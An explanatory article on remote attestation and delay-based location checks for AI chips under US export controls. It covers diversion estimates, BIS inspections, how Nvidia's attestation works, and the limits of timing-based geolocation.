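# Remote attestation and hardware identity as a low-cost way to inspect AI chips

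## Why look for a cheaper check than a site visit?

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and settings to someone elsewhere, who checks the signature. With AI chips, this would let a government or manufacturer find out over the network which chips are in a distant data centre. Officials now mostly either send someone to look or do not find out.

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run AI models, and they carry out thousands of calculations at the same time. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the ones most in demand. Buyers usually get the chips inside servers rather than individually. Some of these servers hold only a handful of chips but weigh several thousand pounds and are as big as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*.

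The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips because of what a foreign military or intelligence service could do with models trained on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, and its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), names weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation as concerns. Restrictions on China began in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A year later the United States tightened them to cover chips designed to fall just under the limits. In January 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that extension and replaced it only in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,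 where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

China can buy some of these chips lawfully. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). So whether finding an Nvidia chip in Shanghai proves an offence depends on which chip it is.

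### Diversion and its scale

Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that the rules do not allow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described how this usually happens. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. He put the size of a shipment at anything from a handful of chips to 10,000. Chinese law does not stop local vendors from selling the chips once they arrive. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 Nvidia servers, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to insist were too big to smuggle. The accused allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers.

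Nobody knows how many chips leave this way, and published figures differ by orders of magnitude. The lowest come from tracing documents. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises two such figures from C4ADS, an American non-profit. C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in the purchases of Chinese institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of Nvidia processors routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These sums are minimums, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named outright, and it judged another route, purchases through nested shell companies, to be the largest.

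The Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and people who knew the deals that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months of 2025. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* gives the asking price as about $489,000 a rack, which would make the total some 2,000 racks. That was about 50% above the American price, so the controls evidently have some effect. For 2024, Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips. Training a frontier model in 2023 took thousands or tens of thousands of chips, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank. The highest estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which, according to Tom's Hardware, attributes around a third of China's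 AI computing power, and possibly most of it, to smuggled chips.

Nvidia disagrees, and told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, Infobae reported. On 1 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. But Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who now runs an analysis firm, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached China, and that some had gone to military research organisations.

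Nvidia's October statement covers only detected diversion, but even that claim is hard to reconcile with the court record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* describes a March 2026 indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, on charges of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. The allegation concerns one scheme, and no court has ruled on it. But if it is even roughly right, "insignificant" is the wrong word for the diversion detected so far, whatever share of China's computing power diverted chips turn out to provide.

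### What an inspector does

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks, and nearly all of them happen after the goods have shipped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst first searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then proposes a visit. This takes a lot of skilled staff time. The auditors found analysts going through millions of records with manual searches and spreadsheets. One analyst looked back 12 months, another five years, and none prepared a risk assessment. Such a search will miss a newly founded shell company with tidy paperwork.

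The officer then needs access to the site. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company, and the officer arranges a date through the US embassy. This notice gives anyone with something to hide time to hide it. Some visits fail at this stage. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 94 "unverified", which means that the end user would not cooperate, or that the officer could not get in or could not find the business or the goods. The company then goes on a watch list, but BIS still does not know where the goods are.

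Inside the building, the officer has to find the right servers among rows of similar-looking cabinets and read their serial numbers. American prosecutors allege that smugglers moving Super Micro servers got around both steps by showing inspectors "dummy servers" and using a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, GZERO Media reports. Because a label can be moved to another server, it doesn't prove which server the officer is looking at. To examine the chip itself, someone has to take the server out of use and open it, which the operator of a busy data centre will not want.

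CNAS estimated the cost of an alternative to site visits, in which owners mail individual chips to American offices abroad at short notice. This would cost about $200 per chip, plus fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year, mostly salaries. The total would be nearly $22,000 per chip at 500 chips a year, and about $2,400 per chip at 5,000.

Finally, the officer compares the numbers with the sales records, which can be incomplete. CNAS observed in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips should be, and proposed a chip registry, a central record that each owner would have to update on resale. A seller's invoice names only the first buyer, so one unreported resale makes it useless. Even a perfect match shows only where the servers were on the day of the visit, and they can be moved the following week.

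Chip companies also make site visits. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use them and to accept in-person inspections. According to GZERO Media, these checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have a strong incentive to make the next sale, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

### What BIS can manage

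BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from about 1,000 in 2021. Export control officers, the staff it posts to embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of them. Only 11 of these officers were abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had none, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a legislative proposal to station at least 30. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council piece from that year. If 11 people did that work, each made close to 150 checks, or three a week, on top of their other duties. At CNAS's figure of $300,000 a year for an official and overheads, the officer's time costs about $2,000 a check, before travel and the analysts' hours. Checks are therefore limited less by money than by the number of officers and the hours each can spend in any one building.

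The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. This figure covers goods of every kind, most of which nobody would want to inspect, and leaves out Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the chip trade that worries the US government goes. The audit's findings on follow-up are more damaging. Of 642 checks that BIS approved over five years, 99 were still open in its system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, BIS had also failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

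BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million Congress enacted for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Congress will settle the final amount. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) said the enforcement unit's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. Enforcement officials overseas would increase from 25 to 65. The 25 may reflect hiring since 2025, or a wider count than the 11. At the 2025 pace, 65 officers would complete fewer than 10,000 checks a year, and those checks would have to cover every kind of controlled good in every country.

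Avellar (2026) argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even the larger budget would not close the gap. Avellar rates site visits as effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would keep them for high-risk exports. A video tour is cheaper, but an operator can stage it or fake the footage with AI. Avellar suggests running a cheap remote test on many chips and sending people where the result looks wrong. Nvidia already has a tracking tool that it will require some foreign data centres to use, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track where their chips are.

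### Which chip, where, whose and for what

An inspector needs to know which chip a server contains, where it is, who uses it, and for what. On a site visit it is easy to treat these as one question, because the inspector sees the chip and the building at once. A remote check has to establish each separately, and the law now depends on all four. Whether a chip may go to China depends on the chip model, and the five-country licence requirement depends on location. The user matters because the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The use matters because the same rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

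Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global figure cited by The Korea Times. An officer could visit a data centre there and find every chip in place with its label intact, without learning who was using the chips.

Confirming from a distance which chip is responding takes a few ideas from cryptography that ordinary bank cards already use. When someone uses a bank card at a ticket gate, the gate has only a fraction of a second to check that the card is genuine, so it has to do so without contacting the bank.

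The card holds a private key that never leaves it. This key is mathematically linked to a public key, and the two very large numbers form a *key pair*. Anyone can have the public key, because existing computers would take impossibly long to work out the private key from it. The card uses the private key to calculate a *digital signature* for a message. No other key can produce that signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one digit of the message changes.

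The card signs a *hash* of the message, a digest of fixed length (256 bits in one common method). The same message always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a second message with that hash. Hashes are therefore useful beyond signatures, for example to check whether someone has altered a long program by comparing its hash with the original's.

The gate has not read this card before, so it has no basis yet for trusting the public key that the card presents. The card therefore also sends a *certificate*, a statement, signed by the bank, that this public key belongs to this card. A second certificate, signed by the card network, confirms that the bank's key is genuine. The gate can check this second certificate because it has stored the network's public key since it was installed.

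A thief could still record a good answer and play it back the next day. To prevent this, the gate starts each exchange by sending a *nonce*, a fresh random number, which the card must sign together with its message. If *m* is the message, *n* the nonce and *H* the hash function, the card returns *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*, *n*)), and the gate accepts if Verify(public key, *H*(*m*, *n*), *s*) is true. A recorded answer fails this check because its signature was made with an earlier nonce.

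This exchange would still work if the number printed on the card were scratched off, and it doesn't reveal who is holding the card or where they are going. The same exchange can identify an AI chip, with the chip in place of the card and its manufacturer in place of the bank, provided that the private key has stayed inside the chip.

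## How does a chip prove which chip it is?

Inspectors mostly identify an AI chip by the serial number printed on the server or circuit board, rather than by a secret key. Anyone who can touch the label can remove or swap it, as the Super Micro case suggests.

A chip also stores identifying numbers electronically, usually a serial number and a UUID (universally unique identifier), a long number that no other device should have. An inspector can get these remotely by having the owner run a program that reads and sends them. For instance, Nvidia's monitoring software has a command that lists a machine's hardware together with its system UUID and machine ID.

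But the serial number passes through a driver, an operating system and a monitoring program before it reaches the inspector. The owner controls all three and can change any of them to send a different number. This would take little skill with Nvidia's software, because Nvidia publishes the source code of the agent, the program that runs on each server, so that customers can audit it. Someone who had shipped a hundred chips to another country could leave one cheap computer behind to keep reporting their serial numbers.

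When Nvidia announced the software, it described the data as read-only and "customer managed and customizable". Read-only means that the program cannot change the chip's settings, but the customer can still change the program. A number from the owner's software is therefore only a claim by the owner. A chip registry could still use such numbers to catch careless fraud, for example when two data centres report the same chip.

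A signed answer means that an inspector no longer has to trust the owner's software. Forging one requires the chip's private key or the help of the manufacturer, which could issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist. An administrator's password and access to the building are not enough. The owner can withhold the answer, but the verifier, the party that sent the question, will detect any change to it when checking the signature.

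The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for secure hardware, adds in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold depending on the result, because logging failed checks gives no protection if nobody reads the log. An export-control agency, for example, could withhold the next shipment.

### One exchange in numbers

Suppose a maker has just produced a chip called A-17. This example uses invented numbers small enough to check on a calculator, but real ones are far longer.

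At the factory, the maker puts the private key 7 into chip A-17. The matching public key is the pair (33, 3), and the maker signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to A-17. Under RSA, a widely used signature method, the chip signs a number by raising it to the power 7, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder as the signature. To check the signature, the verifier raises it to the power 3 and divides by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

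The chip also takes measurements, which are hashes of its settings and of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The maker publishes the correct measurements as reference values. For A-17 they are 417 for the firmware and 302 for the settings. An attestation then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks the nonce 5821 at random and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip hashes its firmware and settings, gets 417 and 302, and puts both into a report with the nonce.
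3. The chip hashes the report. A toy hash will do here: add the three numbers, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The sum is 6540 and the remainder is 6.
4. The chip signs the hash. 6 to the power 7 is 279,936, which leaves 30 after division by 33. The chip sends back the report, the signature 30 and its certificate.
5. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate and looks up whether the maker has since withdrawn it.
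6. The verifier raises 30 to the power 3, which gives 27,000 and leaves 6. It hashes the report itself and also gets 6, so the signature is good. It also confirms that the report contains the nonce it has just sent.
7. The verifier compares 417 and 302 with the reference values. They match, so A-17 passes.

Suppose the owner changes a setting, and the setting's measurement becomes 303. The sum rises to 6541, the hash to 7, and the chip's signature is 28. The signature is valid, because 28 cubed leaves a remainder of 7, which matches the hash. But 303 is not a reference value, so the chip fails. The owner might try to hide the change by editing 303 back to 302 after the chip has signed. The verifier then computes a hash of 6 from the report but gets 7 from the signature, so the chip fails again.

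Without the nonce, the owner could sell the chip and keep replaying a recorded answer. If the next nonce is 7390, the hash is 24, but the recorded signature still gives 6, so it fails the check. (With only 33 possible hashes, an old answer would pass by luck about once in 33 tries, but real hashes have far too many possible values for that.) The nonce also has to be unpredictable. If the verifier counted up from 5821, the owner could have the chip sign next year's nonces in advance and store the answers before shipping it abroad.

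If the verifier doesn't check the certificate, any laptop can pass attestation. It can generate its own key pair, copy the correct measurements from the maker's published list and sign them. The signature will be valid, but the public key won't belong to any of the maker's chips.

The check for withdrawn certificates, or *revocation check*, matters when a private key has leaked. Anyone who knows that A-17's private key is 7 can calculate the signature 30 on any machine. The nonce, measurements and signature will all be correct, and the certificate will be genuine. To catch this, the verifier has to look up the certificate's status, which helps only after the maker has discovered the leak and revoked the certificate.

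### Nvidia's attestation service

Nvidia follows the same steps with more keys and certificates. The company documents only parts of the process, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together the rest from patents, open-source code and experiments. The researchers, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100, one of its data-centre chips.

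Nvidia permanently burns a device key into fuses in each chip during manufacture. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read it. It is less clear which processor produces the reports, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, because both processors belong to the *root of trust*, the part of the chip that a verifier has to trust anyway because nothing else checks it.

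When an H100 starts, permanent start-up code loads the firmware and checks it. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this as secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The chip then calculates another key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

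The verifier collects five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the individual chip, the provisioner that certified the chip, the chip model and Nvidia's root. The last three come from Nvidia's driver, which runs on the owner's machine. A tampered driver could supply a fake root certificate and a complete set of false certificates beneath it. The verifier guards against this by replacing the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

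Next the verifier contacts Nvidia's certificate-status service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This exchange has its own nonce, so the owner can't replay a "good" reply from before the revocation. Nvidia also offers software that keeps local copies of certificate statuses and reference values. That must be convenient for a data centre with a poor connection, but a stored status can be out of date.

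If the certificates are valid, the verifier requests the signed report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and identifies the versions of the driver and the chip's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch the matching reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests.

Nvidia provides the software for this process, so operators don't have to write their own. Its open-source Attestation SDK collects the evidence from the chip, and its Remote Attestation Service compares that evidence with the manifests and returns a signed pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, runs the process once a day or on demand and shows the result on a dashboard. The service is free to owners of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so a routine check requires little from them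 beyond installing the service's agent.

The operator can forward the result to someone else, such as a regulator. According to Nvidia, the result is a bundle of signed tokens, one for the overall verdict and others for the details of each device. But a signed pass can be based on old evidence. Nvidia's *Command Reference* shows that the tool accepts a stored evidence file if the user also supplies its nonce. To confirm that the evidence is recent, the regulator has to choose a new nonce and check that it appears in the token.

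Other companies can also act as verifier. Intel sells a service called Trust Authority that can check Nvidia chips with a locally installed verifier, but according to Intel, the reference values and certificate statuses still come from Nvidia. A government could in principle run such a verifier itself, but it would still rely on Nvidia for that data.

A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia repairs some chips with faulty memory by permanently switching off the bad channels, and the chips then work normally. But the repair changes their measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values as legitimate. Nvidia warned customers that such chips could fail attestation without any security breach, and advised them to update the driver. The Trusted Computing Group worries that one false signal can lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions.

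For export control, this failure would hardly matter. The repaired chip still signs with its own key, and its certificates still identify it. Nvidia's detailed results list the signature, certificates and measurements separately, so an inspector who mainly wants to know which chip replied can see that only the measurements were wrong. The attestation service also gives Fleet Intelligence a pass or fail that combines all three. An agency that relied only on that result might send an inspector abroad to check a chip whose only problem is an outdated driver.

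A failed check does not disable the chip, so any penalty has to come from outside it. In confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects data from the machine's operator, a chip cannot start work until it is marked as ready. But Nvidia leaves that decision to the user or to the software that manages the machines.

### Which chips can do this

Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, was the first Nvidia generation to offer confidential computing, and Blackwell and Vera Rubin also offer it. In this mode, the chip works with a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator of the physical machine cannot read it. Nvidia built its attestation system so that customers could ask for attestation before sending private data to such a machine.

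Hopper chips can sign reports in this mode. Nvidia's release notes list the firmware needed for the H100 and H200, and for the H20 and H800, which the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a single Blackwell chip as identical to Hopper's. Servers usually contain several linked chips, and Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers H100 servers of this kind. The verifier checks both the chips and the NVSwitches that connect them.

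Confidential computing is optional, though, and attestation without it depends heavily on the chip's generation. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the installation guide for the Fleet Intelligence agent, the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, and only outside confidential-computing mode. The agent also monitors Hopper chips, but without attestation. Corelib, Nvidia's library for gathering signed evidence in ordinary mode, lists Blackwell as its only supported generation. Nvidia's announcement of the service names both Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

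If a data centre runs H100s in the ordinary way, Fleet Intelligence will show their temperature, power use and reported identity, but it won't obtain a signature to verify that identity. The chips do have device keys, which they use in confidential-computing mode. This gap matters because many Hopper chips are already in use, and the H200, another Hopper chip, was among the roughly 880,000 chips the US government approved for sale to China.

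A government could require owners of Hopper chips to use confidential-computing mode, but they would need servers with suitable Intel or AMD processors and, for commercial use, a paid licence from Nvidia. The mode can also slow the work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it reduced the speed of a well-configured system by about 1–3% when running finished models, and by 10–13% when eight chips trained a model together. Unadjusted standard software lost 30–40% of its speed. The tests used the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, so the slowdown on an H100 could be different.

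Alternatively, an operator could switch a chip into confidential-computing mode for the check and then switch it back. Gu and colleagues found that a change of mode takes effect only after a reset, which would interrupt the chip's work. That might be tolerable once a quarter, but it would be much harder to justify for a daily check, which runs in the background on Blackwell.

### Chips from other makers

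Nvidia's verifier accepts only certificates from Nvidia's own system, so it cannot identify other companies' chips. AMD, Google or Huawei would each have to put keys into its chips, certify those keys, publish reference values and keep a list of revoked certificates. The message format is less of a problem, because newer accelerators support a shared protocol, SPDM, for exchanging evidence, and Nvidia's results follow a public internet standard. But Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) complained of inconsistent implementations across the industry in the summary of a conference talk.

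Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them out through its cloud. Its attestation tokens for cloud customers have a field for the type of hardware. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the permitted values as two versions of an AMD technology, one Intel technology and Google's own "shielded" virtual machines. All of these protect virtual machines on ordinary server processors, and none identifies a TPU or an AMD AI accelerator.

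Google may still attest its TPUs internally. The Trusted Computing Group article discusses how failed attestations would affect a supercomputer with thousands of TPUs, although it does not name an operator. But an internal check would be of limited use to a foreign government, because the same company would have made the chip, operated it and judged the result. The article says that having different companies make the chip and run the cloud helps protect against collusion, and notes that more cloud companies now make their own chips.

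Chinese accelerators matter less for American export controls, which restrict what China can buy, but an international limit on AI development would have to cover them too. A foreign verifier would then need certificates and reference values from Huawei or another Chinese maker, just as a verifier of H100s needs them from Nvidia.

### What the report contains

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* currently lists 31 entries for each chip. They include the hardware model, an identifier for the individual device, and the versions of its driver and start-up firmware. Others record whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates were valid, expired or revoked, and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. The list also covers the security settings for secure boot and for the debugging functions that engineers use to look inside a running chip.

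The list doesn't give the chip's location, owner or purpose. The only company it identifies is the manufacturer of the firmware. A-17 would produce the same details in a Malaysian university as in a Chinese military laboratory. To find out who bought it, an inspector needs a chip registry that contains the device identifier shown in the result. If the registry lists only the serial numbers printed on the boxes, the inspector can't use that identifier to look up the buyer.

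The report also doesn't prove that the chip is inside the server the verifier contacted. That server could pass the question to A-17 in another building and send back the genuine answer. Nertney and Gilson listed this kind of relay, and the substitution of one component for another, among the problems the industry still has to solve. Nvidia's list has an optional entry for the connections between a chip and the NVSwitches around it. This entry could help show that several chips belong to the same system, but it wouldn't show where that system was.

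Cloud companies fill these gaps from their own records. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a cloud operator's verifier can also take into account whether a device came through the expected supply chain and whether staff installed it in the right data centre. The operator has this information because it buys the equipment and runs the buildings. An export-control officer would have to get it from the operator.

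Fleet Intelligence has a field for location, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list it separately from the result of the integrity check. The service also groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says a newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator picks a zone from a menu. An operator could assign a machine located in Shenzhen to a zone called Malaysia, and its chips would still pass the integrity check.

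## How can a signed reply show where a chip is?

Internet addresses and GPS readings depend on the operator's honesty, as a location picked from a menu does, even though they look more objective.

A machine on the internet has an IP address, a number the network uses to deliver data to it, and databases match these addresses to cities. But the owner of a chip in Shenzhen can pass its traffic through a rented machine in Malaysia, so that the verifier sees a Malaysian address. People do the same with a VPN (virtual private network) to watch television that isn't available in their own country.

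A GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of satellite signals, but these signals can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) cites two experiments in faking them. One cost about $200. In the other, a University of Texas team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. The signals are also weak, and Mulligan (2025) points out in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that they often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

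A rooftop antenna would fix the reception, but it would only show the antenna's location, and the chip could be at the other end of a long cable. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals that are harder to forge, but these also locate only the antenna.

### From delay to distance

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that a chip's owner can't make a signal travel faster than light. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key, as in any attestation, and the server measures the time between sending the nonce and receiving the signed reply.

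Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds a signal can cover at most 200 × *t* km. It has to go out and come back, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is at most half of that:

*d* ≤ ½ × 200 × *t* = 100 × *t* km

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 km between the chip and the landmark. Suppose a verifier with landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Hanoi wants to confirm that chips sold to Malaysia and Vietnam are not in China.

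| Landmark | Round trip | Chip is at most | Nearest large Chinese territory | China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 5 ms | 500 km away | Hainan, about 1,900 km | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur | 25 ms | 2,500 km away | Hainan, about 1,900 km | No |
| Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km away | Land border, about 140 km | Yes |
| Hanoi | 5 ms | 500 km away | Land border, about 140 km | No |

Kuala Lumpur is the easy case because a reply within 19 ms rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away, and a chip in the same city has plenty of time to meet that limit. But a 5 ms reply only places the chip within 500 km, which includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, so it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. The 25 ms reply is inconclusive because it could come from Hainan or from a nearby chip with a bad connection.

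The cut-off in Hanoi is 1.4 ms. For a data centre 100 km from the city in the direction of the border, the signal takes 1 ms even if the cable is perfectly straight, which leaves 0.4 ms for bends in the route, network equipment and the chip's own work. An honest operator there would probably fail every time. The landmark in Kuala Lumpur would not help, because it is about 2,000 km from Hanoi. The verifier would need another landmark much closer to the data centre, perhaps inside it.

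IAPS tried the formula on real network measurements, with an imaginary landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply in 9.33 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. A chip in Shanghai would take 48.48 ms, which allows 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so the formula overstates the distance more than threefold. The error is harmless for export control, because the verifier only needs to know that it can't rule out China.

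The 200 km per millisecond figure assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space can approach 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wants to allow for them can use that speed, which no signal can exceed. But the Tokyo chip's limit would then grow to 1,400 km, which reaches north-eastern China, and a lawful chip would no longer pass. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS suspected that this stricter test might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be.

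### What a late reply can mean

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply is almost no evidence of where the chip is, since the owner may have added the delay.

The internet itself adds a lot of delay. In one of IAPS's examples, data going from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km away, might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. In IAPS's data, the average round trip took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

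Landmarks can remove some of this noise by pinging the chip repeatedly. Congestion only ever lengthens a trip, so the shortest of several is the most accurate. An unsigned follow-up to the IAPS report, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 pings in a row and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

Deliberately delaying replies helps a smuggler more if the verifier tries to estimate the chip's location than if the verifier checks only whether the chip could be in China. Extra delay can only make the chip fail the second check. For location estimates, IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Mulligan adds that slowed replies would give a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe. A poor connection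 would have the same effect, so a wide range is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove tampering.

A missing reply doesn't show where a chip is. The chip might be in Shenzhen, awaiting repair, or behind a firewall that blocks unsolicited messages, as most do by default. Avellar notes that a chip also can't reply from a crate or a warehouse. If smugglers divert it on the way to the data centre, the verifier learns only that it is overdue.

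An owner can speed up the reply by using dark fibre, which is optical cable that has been laid but has no regular traffic. Anyone can rent a strand of it, and the signal then avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. The signal still can't travel faster than 200 km per millisecond, so the formula above holds.

But a private cable could defeat a verifier who tries to improve on the formula. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than the limit, so a landmark can learn from experience what distance a delay usually indicates. The unsigned follow-up, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks ping one another and draw a curve that covers about 95% of the distances they observe. Suppose the curve shows that a 10 ms round trip normally means no more than 500 km. A chip 900 km away could reply within 10 ms over a private cable and pass as being within 500 km,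 whereas the strict limit of 1,000 km would have left its location in doubt.

IAPS priced such a cable between Kaliningrad, Russia, and Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km apart, at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure is well below the $489,000 asking price of one smuggled rack, so the strict formula seems the better choice when the stakes are high, even though it clears fewer chips whose owners are honest.

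### Where to put the landmarks

Each landmark that gets a reply defines a circle around itself, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles. Adding landmarks helps mainly when the new ones are closer to the chip. A landmark 50 km away can give a smaller circle than any of a hundred landmarks on another continent.

The number of landmarks a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to check. IAPS thought several dozen at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. A few could cover each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need roughly one for each big city or subregion.

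Finding a chip without knowing where it is supposed to be takes more landmarks. The unsigned follow-up cites a European study that located machines to within 100 km with 80 landmarks, and an American one that reached a similar precision with 450. Mulligan reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a location-checking law, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km) but gives no data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls the method "relatively low precision". An error of 100 km matters little in Kuala Lumpur, but near Hanoi it is most of the distance to the border.

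Landmarks in or near a restricted country give the tightest circles but are the easiest for that country's agents to reach. Whoever controls a landmark can make it report false times. According to a 2021 study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

An owner could also build fake landmarks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes a chip that measures its own distance to well-known Google servers. The owner can set up machines inside a private data centre that answer under the same addresses, and the chip will calculate that it is 5 ms from Google. The real servers can prevent this by authenticating their messages. Having the landmark measure the delay also helps, because then nobody has to trust a clock in the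 owner's building.

### Timing the right machine

AI chips generally don't connect directly to the internet. The server's ordinary processor, the CPU, receives the question, passes it to the chip and sends back the answer. An inspector might therefore be tempted to do two checks, one that times the server and one that verifies the chip's signature.

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur pings a server, which replies in 3 ms. The landmark then sends a nonce and requests a signed report. The server forwards the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, waits for the signature and passes it back. Both checks pass, because the ping was fast, the nonce is fresh and the signature is genuine. But the ping timed the server in Malaysia, not the chip in China that signed the report.

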